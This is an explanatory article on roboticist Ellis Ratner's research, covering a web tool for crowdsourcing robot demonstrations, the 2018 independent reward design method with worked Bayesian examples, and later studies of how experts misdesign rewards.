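# Ellis Ratner: robotics research and career

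## Undergraduate research and the 2015 paper on robot demonstrations

Ellis Ratner is a roboticist who worked with the robotics researcher Anca Dragan at the University of California, Berkeley. Ratner's best-known work is a 2018 method for telling a robot what to aim for. The designer writes a separate objective for each environment, and an algorithm uses these to infer a single objective to use everywhere. Ratner's earlier research, begun as an undergraduate, addressed the related problem of how to collect large numbers of examples from people who show a robot what to do.

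### Planners, rewards and demonstrations

A robot that has to cross a room or reach into a cupboard needs a motion planner, a program that computes a trajectory. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that takes the robot to its goal without a collision. For an arm, the state is roughly the angle of every joint. Planning gets much harder as a robot gains degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move. If each joint of a seven-jointed arm had only ten possible positions, the arm would have ten million postures. Mounting the arm on a base that can roll in two directions and turn, with ten settings for each, would raise the number to ten billion. No planner can check them all, so much of the skill in designing one is in guiding its search.

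Many trajectories usually reach the goal, and some are much better than others. A reward function gives each trajectory a number, and the planner tries to make that number as large as possible. (A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Designers commonly build the reward out of features, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as its length or its closeness to a vase, and put a weight on each:

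R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φᵢ(ξ) is the value of feature i, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a robot carrying a cup loses 1 point for every metre it travels and 5 more for every metre it spends close to the vase. A direct path of 4 metres, one of them beside the vase, scores −9. A detour of 6 metres that stays clear of the vase scores −6, so the planner takes the detour. The weights are hard to choose, and changing them can change the robot's path. If the designer had set the vase penalty at 1 instead of 5, the direct path would have scored −5 and the planner would have chosen it.

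Showing the robot what to do avoids some of that. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) describes learning from demonstration as a family of techniques for learning a task policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) from a human teacher's examples. An algorithm can also use the examples to infer a reward function under which they would have scored well, or a planner can store the demonstrated paths and reuse pieces of them. Ratner's undergraduate project was closest to this last use.

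Examples are hard to collect. A teacher can move the robot's arm through the task by hand or steer it from a distance, but both methods tie up a person and an expensive machine for every recording. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain and Wojcik also argued that people often find it hard and unintuitive to demonstrate the best trajectory on an arm with many degrees of freedom. They had the robot propose a trajectory instead, so the user only had to improve on it. Ratner and three collaborators still used full demonstrations but tried to make them cheap to give.

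### Bowdoin and Carnegie Mellon

Ratner entered Bowdoin College, a liberal arts college in Brunswick, Maine, in 2010. Ratner began working on robotics with the computer science professor Eric Chown the summer after freshman year, according to *Ellis Ratner ’14 Wins Goldwater Scholarship*, a Bowdoin news item from spring 2013. Chown ran the Northern Bites, Bowdoin's team in RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. *The Northern Bites 2013 Standard Platform League Team* (Chown, Mamantov and colleagues, 2013), which Ratner co-authored, describes a team made up entirely of undergraduates, most of them working without course credit, at a college of fewer than 1,600 students.

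Ratner worked on localization, according to The Bowdoin Orient, the student newspaper. A soccer robot has to keep working out from its sensor readings where it is on the field as it walks. In the 2013 season the team finished replacing one standard technique for this, the extended Kalman filter, with another, the particle filter. A Kalman filter keeps a single best estimate with a margin of error, whereas a particle filter keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the latest observations. The particle filter can therefore track several possible positions at once, which is useful on a field whose two halves look alike. Chown and colleagues found the new system substantially better, and easier for new students to understand and change. They cite a technical report by another team member, Edward Googins, for the filter, so the change should not be credited to Ratner alone.

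The team also rewrote more than 250,000 lines of code that year. "It's a big issue dealing with legacy code," Ratner told The Bowdoin Orient. The Northern Bites later finished second at the 2013 US Open and in the top eight at the world championship. Bowdoin College still lists Ratner on the team for 2014.

Ratner spent the summer of 2012 as a paid intern at Charles River Analytics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he helped researchers with robots that map unknown terrain as they navigate it. In 2013 he was one of 272 students in the United States to receive the Goldwater Scholarship, which gave up to $7,500 a year to undergraduates planning careers in mathematics, science or engineering. His main interest was still localization and mapping. According to Bowdoin College, he intended to earn a doctorate in robotics, and in his scholarship application he mentioned a teaching post and close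 ties to industry.

The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Robotics Institute Summer Scholars Working Papers Journal* (2013) lists Ratner among that year's 34 Summer Scholars. The programme places undergraduates on research projects with the institute's faculty, postdoctoral fellows and graduate students. That summer Ratner moved from work on locating robots to a group working on motion planning, which he had described beforehand as "like navigation but includes navigating robotic arms as well."

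The result was a piece of software and a poster about it, *An Infrastructure for Recording User Demonstrations of Complex Tasks*, by Ratner, Mike Phillips, Benjamin Cohen and Maxim Likhachev. Ratner and Likhachev published together again years later. The software let a person demonstrate a household task on a simulated PR2, a research robot with two seven-jointed arms and a wheeled base that can move in any direction. One sample task was to collect cake ingredients from around a kitchen and set each on a blue marker.

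A researcher first built the scene by dragging in fixed and movable objects, then defined the task as a list of goals, such as picking up a bottle and placing it elsewhere. The demonstrator then had to control seven degrees of freedom in the robot's arm and three in its base, two for position on the floor and one for heading. Because setting all ten at once with a mouse is awkward, the demonstrator placed a waypoint for either the base or the gripper, and a basic controller moved that part towards it. The group called this a carrot controller, after the carrot on a stick. As the robot moved, the software checked for collisions and for violations of joint limits and other constraints. It recorded both the grasps the demonstrator chose and the motion that carried them out, and it could replay all or part of a demonstration from the file.

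This division of labour makes sense for untrained people because they supply the judgement a planner lacks about where to go and how to grasp an object, while the software handles the geometry, which people are bad at. The group made mouse-only controls for novices and a second set for advanced users that added the keyboard. Ten people tried the system in a preliminary study, and Ratner and colleagues planned to use the results to make it easier to operate. They also planned to move the tool into a web browser and publish the data.

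Ratner continued the project after returning to Maine. The programme for Bowdoin College's *Commencement* (2014) lists Ratner's honors project as "An Infrastructure to Support Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations," the only honors project in computer science that year. Ratner graduated magna cum laude on May 24, 2014, as a member of Phi Beta Kappa, with a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics and a minor in physics. Ratner also received the department's Senior-Year Prize.

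### The browser tool

The finished version appeared a year later at the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Seattle. *A Web-based Infrastructure for Recording User Demonstrations of Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (Ratner, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) starts from the bottleneck described above: roboticists value demonstrations highly, but gathering them takes so long that few groups have a sizeable dataset. Mobile manipulation tasks require a robot to drive and use its arm, as in the cake example.

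They let people give demonstrations without coming to the laboratory. The robot is simulated, so no one has to book a real one or risk breaking it. The interface runs in an ordinary web browser, and the user installs nothing else. The simulation is lightweight, meaning that it leaves out computation the task does not need, which helps one server support ten demonstrators at the same time. If each demonstration took five minutes, one server could collect 120 an hour, compared with 12 from a real PR2 with one teacher.

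Ratner and colleagues recruited demonstrators through existing crowdsourcing platforms, where large numbers of people do small jobs online. Other researchers had already crowdsourced robot demonstrations. In *Crowdsourcing for closed-loop control*, 132 people around the world steered a robot through a maze over the web and produced 276 demonstrations, but they only had to drive forward and turn. Ratner and colleagues asked people with no background in robotics to coordinate a robot's base, arm and gripper, which is much harder. The waypoint scheme from the Carnegie Mellon summer shows one way to make this manageable for them. The group released the resulting dataset to other roboticists.

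The group tried three ways of using the recorded demonstrations with a robot. One was to teach it to grasp objects. For this, the valuable part of a recording is the moment when the user takes hold of an object. Many grips will lift a mug, but a person about to pour from it will not choose one that covers the rim. The earlier poster had listed the study of such context-dependent grasps as a use for the tool.

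They also taught a robot dexterous manipulation tasks such as scooping. Unlike carrying a bottle to a table, scooping depends mainly on the path the tool takes. The start and end points alone would not lead a planner to dip the tool and bring it up level, but a demonstration includes those motions. A light simulation would probably also be weakest at scooping, since such simulations tend to leave out physical details that affect how the scooped material behaves.

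The last use was to speed up planning for movements of the whole body, base and arm together, and it drew on work that Phillips, Cohen and Likhachev already had under way. Their experience graphs store earlier paths, which may come from the planner's own past solutions or from people. The planner then runs a version of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores states in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. An experience graph adjusts that estimate to favour stored paths. The search follows a stored path for as long as it is useful, then plans the rest from scratch.

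There was separate evidence that human demonstrations help such a planner. Phillips, Hwang and colleagues had people guide the arms of a real PR2 by hand to open doors and drawers, and report that adding these demonstrations to an experience graph dramatically accelerated planning for similar tasks. Those demonstrations were given in person rather than recorded by strangers on the web. But of the three uses for crowd data, this one is probably the most tolerant of clumsy demonstrations, because a planner can drop the bad parts, whereas a robot that copies the whole demonstration will be clumsy too.

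*RoboTurk* (2018) describes nearly the same problem as the 2015 paper, that research on learning manipulation from demonstrations had been limited to datasets of modest size. It presents a crowdsourcing platform on which people steer a robot arm by moving a smartphone. *Habitat-Web*, code released by the GitHub user Ram81 for collecting demonstrations through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, again combines a browser, a simulator and paid crowd workers. Both projects may have been developed independently of Ratner's tool, but they suggest that the group had identified a real obstacle and a sensible way to address it.

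The conference record for the 2015 paper lists Ratner and colleagues under Bowdoin's computer science department, although Ratner had graduated a year earlier. The listing most likely reflects where the work began and doesn't show that Ratner was in Maine in 2015. No source found covers the time between Ratner's Bowdoin degree and Berkeley, where Ratner began working on written rewards, the other way of instructing a robot.

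## The 2018 method for designing rewards one environment at a time

Ratner's next known project dealt with the weights themselves. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) introduced the method of writing a separate reward for each environment and combining the rewards afterwards. The paper appeared in the proceedings of Robotics: Science and Systems, a conference held in Pittsburgh in June 2018.

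### The Berkeley setting

Anca Dragan runs the InterACT Lab (Interactive Autonomy and Collaborative Technologies) at UC Berkeley. According to a biography from CIPPRS, a Canadian image-processing society, the lab redesigns robotics algorithms for interaction and coordination with people. Dragan joined the Berkeley faculty in 2015 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Ratner had spent the summer of 2013. No source found gives the date Ratner arrived at Berkeley. Ratner's first papers with Dragan date from 2018, according to the publication list in rankdblp's *Ellis Ratner*, which derives from the computer science bibliography DBLP.

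The other co-author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2013 to 2020, advised by Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. Much of his research concerned machines that are uncertain about their objective. In a 2017 paper, he and his advisers showed that a robot is more likely to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain how much good its actions will do. He was also first author of the inverse reward design paper, from which Ratner's method takes its central assumption.

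Dragan and Hadfield-Menell both belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre led by Russell. On the evidence found, Ratner collaborated with CHAI researchers, but nothing shows that Ratner was a member. As of September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* page lists Dragan among the faculty and Hadfield-Menell among the alumni, but does not list Ratner as a graduate student, alumnus or affiliate. CHAI (2017) announced the inverse reward design paper as work by its researchers, but its news page for March to July 2018 includes other papers by Dragan and not the 2018 paper with Ratner. The acknowledgements in the 2017 paper include CHAI, while those in the 2018 paper name the US Air Force's research office (AFOSR) and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

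### Why tuning goes in circles

Designers usually choose a few training environments to represent the conditions a robot will meet, then adjust one set of weights until the robot behaves well in all of them. Ratner and colleagues call this joint reward design. They argue that a change which corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another, so the designer has to keep readjusting the weights.

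The robot with the cup and the vase shows how this happens. In the first room, the robot prefers the 6-metre detour to the 4-metre direct path only when the extra penalty for the one metre beside the vase is above 2. In a second room, the direct path is 5 metres, again with one beside the vase, and the detour is 9. The designer thinks this detour is too long and wants the robot to take the direct path, which requires a penalty below 4. A penalty of 5 therefore works in the first room but not the second, and if the designer cuts it to 1 to correct this, the robot will take the direct path in the first room too.

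With one weight and two rooms, the designer will soon find a value between 2 and 4. But a robot working in a home has to avoid furniture, give fragile objects more space, and keep a comfortable distance from people, especially from their heads. Each of these needs a weight, and the weights have to meet different requirements in each room. Ratner and colleagues called their method independent reward design. With it, the designer in the two-room example could write 5 for the first room and 1 for the second, without having to find one value for both.

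Ratner and the paper's other authors present all this mainly as a matter of effort and frustration. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues on how AI systems can cause accidents, only for the point that reward functions are hard to spell out because a designer has to turn intuition into numbers. No interview, essay or talk was found in which Ratner discusses AI safety, so the co-written sentence citing that paper, which doesn't mention the risks of advanced AI, is the closest thing to a public view on the subject.

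### Inverse reward design

A reward can pass every test its designer runs and still be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward that favours short trips and penalises grass, but leaves out lava because there is none where she tests the robot. When the robot later meets lava, the reward for crossing it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

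Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' remedy is to treat the written reward, which they call the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward, which captures what Alice wants. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava heavily produces the same path as one that ignores it. Alice's choice of a reward that ignores lava is therefore no evidence against one that penalises it, and the robot should keep both in mind. The researchers compare this to how people understand speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would normally have said so.

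The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward the better the behaviour it causes *in the training environment* scores under the true reward. The designer need not be able to write down the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as knowing it only implicitly.

Writing a reward can be seen as an indirect way of showing a robot one good path, which connects this method to Ratner's earlier work on demonstrations. In one of the 2017 paper's approximations, the robot plans with the proxy reward in the training environment, then treats the resulting behaviour as an expert's demonstration. It can then infer a reward from that demonstration, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more copies of the demonstration it counts.

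### From one proxy to many

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted robots to be careful where their rewards might not apply. Ratner and colleagues adapted the same assumption to make the reward easier to write.

Let w be the weights of a candidate for the true reward, and let vᵢ be the proxy weights the designer wrote for environment Mᵢ. The aim is a posterior, the probability of each candidate w once all n proxies are known. By Bayes' rule it depends on how probable each candidate was beforehand, P(w), and on how likely a designer with that true reward would be to write these proxies:

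P(w | v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(vₙ | w, Mₙ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To split the evidence into a simple product, Ratner and colleagues assume that the proxies are conditionally independent given the true reward, meaning that the designer writes each proxy by looking only at its own environment. Without this assumption, the second proxy could depend on the first, which the designer has just written.

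Each factor in the product comes from the model of a fallible designer:

P(v | w, M) = exp(β R(ξᵥ; w)) / Z(w)

Here ξᵥ is the best trajectory in environment M under the proxy v, and R(ξᵥ; w) is that trajectory's score under the candidate true reward w. The number β sets how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer writes proxies at random, and when β is large the designer almost always writes one that leads to the best available trajectory.

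The method does better than averaging the designer's numbers because its formula depends on each proxy only through the trajectory it produces. If the designer had written a vase penalty of 20 instead of 5 in the first room, the average of the two proxies would rise from 3 to 10.5, and a robot using that average would take the long detour in the second room. But penalties of 20 and 5 produce the same path in the first room, so the posterior would not change. The only penalties that make both chosen paths best would still be those between 2 and 4.

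The denominator Z(w) sums exp(β R(ξᵥ; w)) over every proxy the designer might have written. Without it, the inference would favour rewards that score every trajectory highly. A candidate that penalises no terrain would get exp(0) = 1, more than any candidate that penalises terrain on the chosen route, even though the designer's choice of route does not support it. Dividing by Z(w) measures how good the chosen trajectory is compared with the others that a proxy could have produced.

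Z(w) is hard to compute because continuous weights allow infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the trajectory it produces. Ratner and colleagues estimate Z(w) by Monte Carlo integration. They draw k proxies at random, with each weight between 0 and 1, plan a trajectory ξⱼ for each, and take the average.

Ẑ(w) = (1/k) × [exp(β R(ξ₁; w)) + … + exp(β R(ξₖ; w))]

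The planned trajectories depend on the sampled proxies and the environment but not on w, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate w. With 1,000 samples and five environments, it must still solve 5,000 planning problems before inference begins, which is quick on a small grid but much slower for a seven-jointed arm.

The last step is to draw samples from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, which starts at some candidate w and proposes a small random change. It moves to the new candidate if that candidate is more probable. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new candidate's probability divided by the current one's, and stays put if it doesn't move. Over a long run, it visits each region of candidates roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Because the algorithm uses only ratios, any constant shared by all candidates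 cancels, but Z(w) doesn't because it differs between candidates. Statisticians call such distributions doubly intractable.

### A small example

For example, a robot is penalized for each cell it crosses, and there are only three possible true rewards, all equally likely at the start. In environment A, the robot can cross two cells of gravel or one of grass, and under the designer's proxy reward it takes the gravel. In environment B, it can cross one cell of gravel or one of water, and it again takes the gravel under the proxy. The example assumes that β is 1 and that half of all possible proxies lead to each route.

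Under candidate T1, where the penalty is 3 for grass and 1 for gravel, the gravel route in A scores −2 and the grass route −3. The likelihood of the designer's choice is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³), or 0.731, leaving out a factor of 2 that is the same for every candidate. Under T2, gravel has the higher penalty, so the gravel route scores −6 and the grass route −1, and the likelihood falls to 0.007. The other likelihoods are calculated the same way.

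| Candidate | Grass | Gravel | Water | Likelihood in A | Likelihood in B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.658 |
| T2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| T3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.340 |

The last column is the product of the two likelihoods in each row, rescaled so that the column adds up to 1. Environment A nearly rules out T2. It cannot distinguish T1 from T3, which differ only in the penalty for water, and B distinguishes them only partly. If T3 is true, the designer made a mistake in B, but it lost only half a point, and such mistakes are common when β is 1.

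Weighting each candidate by its posterior gives mean costs of about 3.00 for grass, 1.00 for gravel and 1.49 for water. The robot will now cross one cell of water rather than one of grass, even though the designer never compared the two.

### Planning with the average

Ratner and colleagues have the robot choose the trajectory with the highest expected reward over the posterior. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the same as planning once with the mean weights, so the robot can use an ordinary planner without running it more often. They acknowledge that planning this way ignores the robot's uncertainty.

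Suppose the robot above has to cross either two cells of water or one of grass. The mean costs are 2.98 and 3.00, so it takes the water. The water route is worse under both T1 and T2, which have a combined probability of 0.66, and has the lower mean only because it is much better under T3. Taking it may be a reasonable risk if the worst outcome is wet wheels, but a poor one if water could destroy the robot.

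In the 2017 paper, the robot plans more cautiously by drawing a set of likely candidates for the true reward from the posterior and picking the trajectory whose lowest score across the set is highest. In this example, the penalty could be 4 for water and at most 3 for grass, so the robot would take the grass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They found that its worst-case choice can depend on where the reward scale's zero is set. If the robot scores both routes relative to the water route, grass is 2 points worse in the worst case, so the robot keeps to the water. If it scores them relative to the grass route, it keeps to the grass. When the robot uses the mean instead, adding a constant to every trajectory's reward never changes the plan. Ratner and colleagues leave risk-averse planning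 as an option, and the mean seems a reasonable default for a method meant to save designers' time.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Conditional independence is the easiest assumption to doubt, because people remember what they did a few minutes ago. Suppose a third environment offers the same choice as B, one cell of gravel or one of water, and the designer keeps the old weights without thinking about them. The method treats this as new evidence, and the probability of T1 rises from 0.658 to 0.789. A consistent misjudgement does more damage, because a designer who overrates the danger of water in every environment will steadily raise the probability the robot assigns to the wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such systematic errors among the things their model leaves out.

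Some memory is harmless, though. If the designer carries over a grass weight to a map with no grass, the weight cannot affect the trajectory there, so it does not change the inference.

The results also depend on β, which someone has to choose. At β = 5, the posterior for T1 rises to 0.93 and T3 falls to 0.07, so if T3 is true and the designer made one mistake, the method strongly favors the wrong costs. At β = 0.1, the designer's choices have little influence. The mean costs become 2.50 for grass, 1.50 for gravel and 1.46 for water, so the robot would take the grass in A and the water in B, reversing both of the designer's choices. β has no natural default value, because multiplying all the true costs by ten has the same effect on the likelihood as multiplying β by ten.

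The choice of candidates can matter even more. Suppose there is a fourth candidate, T4, with costs of 3 for grass, 1 for gravel and 5 for water. T4 fits both of the designer's choices and becomes the most probable candidate, at 0.47. The mean cost of water rises to 3.14, and the robot now prefers grass to water. The example's confident comparison of grass and water therefore came largely from the list of candidates, because the designer had shown only that gravel was better than either. Continuous weights avoid such a crude list, but anything the training environments leave undetermined still depends on the prior.

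A missing feature is worse, because then none of the candidate rewards is correct. Suppose the designer steered the robot off the grass in A because a sprinkler was running there, and the reward has no feature for sprinklers. The inference will assign the whole penalty to grass, and the robot will also avoid grass where no sprinkler is running. *Active Inverse Reward Design* notes that the candidates for the true reward need not come from the same set as the proxies, so an engineer could include features that the designer never uses. Someone still has to think of adding a sprinkler feature, and the training set needs at least one map with grass and no sprinkler on it.

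## How the reward design method was tested and what followed

Ratner and colleagues compared independent reward design with joint design in two main studies, then ran three more to find out when the advantage of independent design holds. They recruited all participants through Mechanical Turk, from US workers with an approval rating of at least 95%. Each participant used both methods, so differences in skill between people could not explain the results.

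### Grid maps and a robot arm

In the first study, 30 people designed rewards for a robot crossing a grid whose coloured cells stood for five kinds of terrain. They set the weight of each terrain with a slider. None of the five training maps contained every terrain. Participants saw all five maps at once for joint design and one at a time for independent design.

The researchers chose the true reward themselves so that they could score the results. They hid it from participants, showed them the path it produced on each map, and asked them to find slider settings that reproduced that path. The researchers then used each participant's result to plan routes on 100 randomly generated maps and measured the regret, which is the true reward lost by following a given plan instead of the best one.

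Independent design was faster than joint design and gave lower regret, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants also found it much easier, giving it a mean rating of 5.49, compared with 2.35 for joint design, across six questions about speed, ease and frustration.

The second study had 60 participants and used a simulated Jaco, a robot arm with seven joints, in a household scene with a table, a vase and a person. Participants weighted four features: how close the robot's hand came to the person's head, the person's torso and the vase, and how far it was from the table. After changing a weight, they could run the planned motion and compare it with the target. Independent design again took less time, produced lower regret and was easier to use.

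Averaged over both studies, independent design took 51.4% less time than joint design, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use and gave 69.8% less regret. Ease-of-use ratings rose by 134% in the grid study, so the rise in the arm study must have been well below 84.6%.

### Dividing the task or inferring the reward

In this comparison, the robot used a joint designer's reward exactly as written but combined the independent rewards by Bayesian inference, so some of the improvement might have come from the inference alone. To check, Ratner and colleagues added an "augmented" version of joint design, which treats the single reward as if the designer had written it five times, once for each environment, and then applies the same inference.

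In the earlier example of the robot with the cup, any vase penalty between 2 and 4 works in both rooms. If a joint designer settles on 3.9, an ordinary robot uses 3.9 everywhere. A robot using the augmented version also considers the other penalties in that range, because they lead to the same two paths.

The inference lowered the regret of joint design on the grid, but independent design still had significantly less regret, both there and with the arm. This is good evidence that dividing the task helps in itself. Because the inference uses only the resulting trajectories, a person who matched every target path would end up with the same posterior under either method. This suggests that the remaining gap comes largely from people who could not match all the paths with a single setting.

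Neither study tested a simpler way of combining the separate rewards, such as averaging their weights, so it is unclear how much worse that would have done.

### When the advantage shrinks

Ratner and colleagues had picked the maps for the first study by hand to resemble real robotics work. They then returned to the grid for three more studies, each with 80 people, to vary the conditions. On average, independent design took 25.7% less time and gave 43.6% less regret, a clear advantage, though smaller than before.

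One study varied how many rewards worked on each map, meaning they reproduced the target path exactly, and how many worked on all five maps, as joint design requires. As expected, people using independent design spent less time on maps where more rewards worked. But independent design reduced regret significantly only when many rewards worked on each map. When few did, designing a reward for a single map could be almost as hard as designing one for all five.

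Difficult maps also led to lower regret overall. If only vase penalties between 2.9 and 3.1 produced the right path in the cup example, a designer who found that path would have chosen a penalty close to the true one. However, the researchers used only one set of five maps for each combination of difficulty and overlap, so some of these differences may come from the particular maps.

Another study varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Independent design tended to do better with three or four terrains, and the methods were about equal with two or five. Ratner and colleagues had predicted this, because designers have only one trade-off to get right with two terrains, and with all five they have to set every weight on every map, so dividing the task saves no effort. The evidence is strongest for ease of use, because the differences in time and regret were not statistically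 significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

The last study used sets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 maps. Independent design gave lower regret and better ratings overall, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five maps. A joint designer has little to reconcile when there are only three maps, and an independent designer must write another reward for each map added. Ratner and colleagues hoped to help with uses such as self-driving cars, but engineers there may have thousands of traffic scenes and would need a way to choose a few good ones.

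### Known targets and consistent wishes

The order of the tasks is unlikely to explain the main result. In the grid study, everyone used independent design first, so practice may have helped joint design, although tiredness may have hurt it. The arm study, which balanced the order after a pilot had shown strong learning effects, reached the same conclusion. The three later studies used the same order as the grid study.

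A more serious limit is that participants copied a path instead of deciding what they wanted. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did it to stop people from interpreting the task differently. It also gave participants a clear stopping point and guaranteed that their separate answers could fit together, since one hidden reward had produced all the target paths. A designer at work may want behavior in the kitchen and the hallway that no single set of weights can produce. The researchers had also supplied the right features, only four or five of them.

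*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) examines what happens when two sources of evidence about a reward conflict because at least one rests on a wrong assumption. The standard Bayesian method multiplies the two likelihoods for each candidate reward, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Suppose candidate A gives the first source a likelihood of 0.9 and the second 0.001, candidate B does the reverse, and candidate C gives both 0.05. The products are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.0025, so C has a probability of 0.58 after rescaling, although it explains neither source well. The rescaling hides how badly all three candidates fit the combined evidence.

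Krasheninnikov and colleagues' alternative simulates behaviour under each of the two rewards, mixes the results in random proportions and infers a reward that would explain each mixture. This produces a range of compromises between the two. Following an inferred reward is at worst as bad as following the worse of the two original rewards. The method can still miss the true reward if each original is wrong about a different feature, and a variant that covers this case gives less guidance on what to do. The researchers tested both methods only in a small simulated kitchen, but their argument applies directly to independent design, which multiplies together one likelihood per environment.

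### Choosing the next environment

Dragan returned to the question of which environments a designer should see. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes them. After each reward the designer writes, the robot updates its posterior and looks for an environment where another reward would teach it the most. The designer can then revise one reward for all the environments so far or write a separate one for the new environment. The second option is Ratner's method. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* cites the 2018 paper for the finding that this option is less of a burden, and it thanks Ratner for feedback. It appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning in London.

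The robot scores each possible environment M by how much it expects its uncertainty about the true weights w to fall:

f(M) = H(w | rewards so far) − E[H(w | rewards so far and a new one for M)]

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the posterior is, and E is the average over the answers the designer might give. In the terrain example, the robot is unsure whether water costs 2 or 0.5. A map with a choice between two cells of water and one of grass would help a lot, because the better route depends on the cost of water. A choice between grass and gravel would not help, because the robot should take the gravel in either case.

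He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with six features in its reward. With simulated designers, the scenes the robot chose led to lower regret than random scenes or the most crowded ones, under both ways of writing rewards. Some of the useful scenes looked easy. In one, the road was nearly empty, with two other cars, but the current reward made the car crash.

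They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds. The robot's choices of scenes again did best, with the fewest failures on seven tests such as collisions and driving off the road, and they exposed near misses that none of those tests would have caught. The study compared ways of choosing scenes, so it did not test independent against joint design again. The search also takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan a trajectory for every candidate reward in every candidate scene. With 500 rewards and 100 scenes, it has to make 50,000 plans per round.

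*Active Inverse Reward Design* gets more information from a single environment by limiting which rewards the designer can choose. In its example, Alice's flight-booking program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, which reveals nothing about how much she dislikes flying overnight. The program then offers her two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice shows how she weighs price against sleep. With simulated designers, five small choices like this were enough to outperform ordinary inverse reward design. People may find such choices harder, since the two rewards can lead to behaviour that is bad in different ways.

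### How experts go wrong

Specialists commonly face the problem that Ratner and colleagues set out to solve. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process had adjusted a reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found the same habit in 92% of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which earn the most reward.

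Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design a reward for a simple game. An agent on a small grid has to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The experts gave a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners of the grid, 83% of their rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

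This is direct evidence that even a reward written by an expert can suit one environment and fail in another. Booth and colleagues cite the 2018 method and say their findings support its premise that a written reward is only evidence of what the designer wants. They did not test whether the method would have recovered the designer's goal.

Many of the errors arose because most of the experts ranked how good each state was without working out what the agent would gain over time. One gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. The best plan under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points at every step.

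Another of their findings poses more of a problem for Ratner's approach. Of 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had passed over another that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the experts had fitted their rewards to the program they were using. The 2018 inference method assumes that the robot finds the best trajectory under the written reward. That is reasonable for a good motion planner on a small problem, but a learning program often fails to find that trajectory. If a designer raises a weight to make up for a poor learner, the method will wrongly treat the correction as a preference.

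### Scoring rewards and generating them

Training a robot to test a reward is slow, so some later researchers have looked for faster checks. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. Without ties, the coefficient is (P − Q) / (P + Q), where P is the number of pairs of behaviours in the same order in both rankings and Q is the number in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1.

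In one example, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe drive with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward ranks the other five pairs correctly, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. When 11 practitioners chose between two rewards for the hunger game, they picked the better one 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it.

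In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient led to successful landings 63% of the time, against 20% for the five who did not. In groups this small, one person can change the result a lot. The 20% average has a reported standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward almost always worked and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The coefficient measures how close designers are, but they still have to find one set of weights that satisfies every requirement.

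*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing game, reports that the coefficient also needed enough comparisons to become a reliable guide. The main experiments collected at most 40, which was probably too few.

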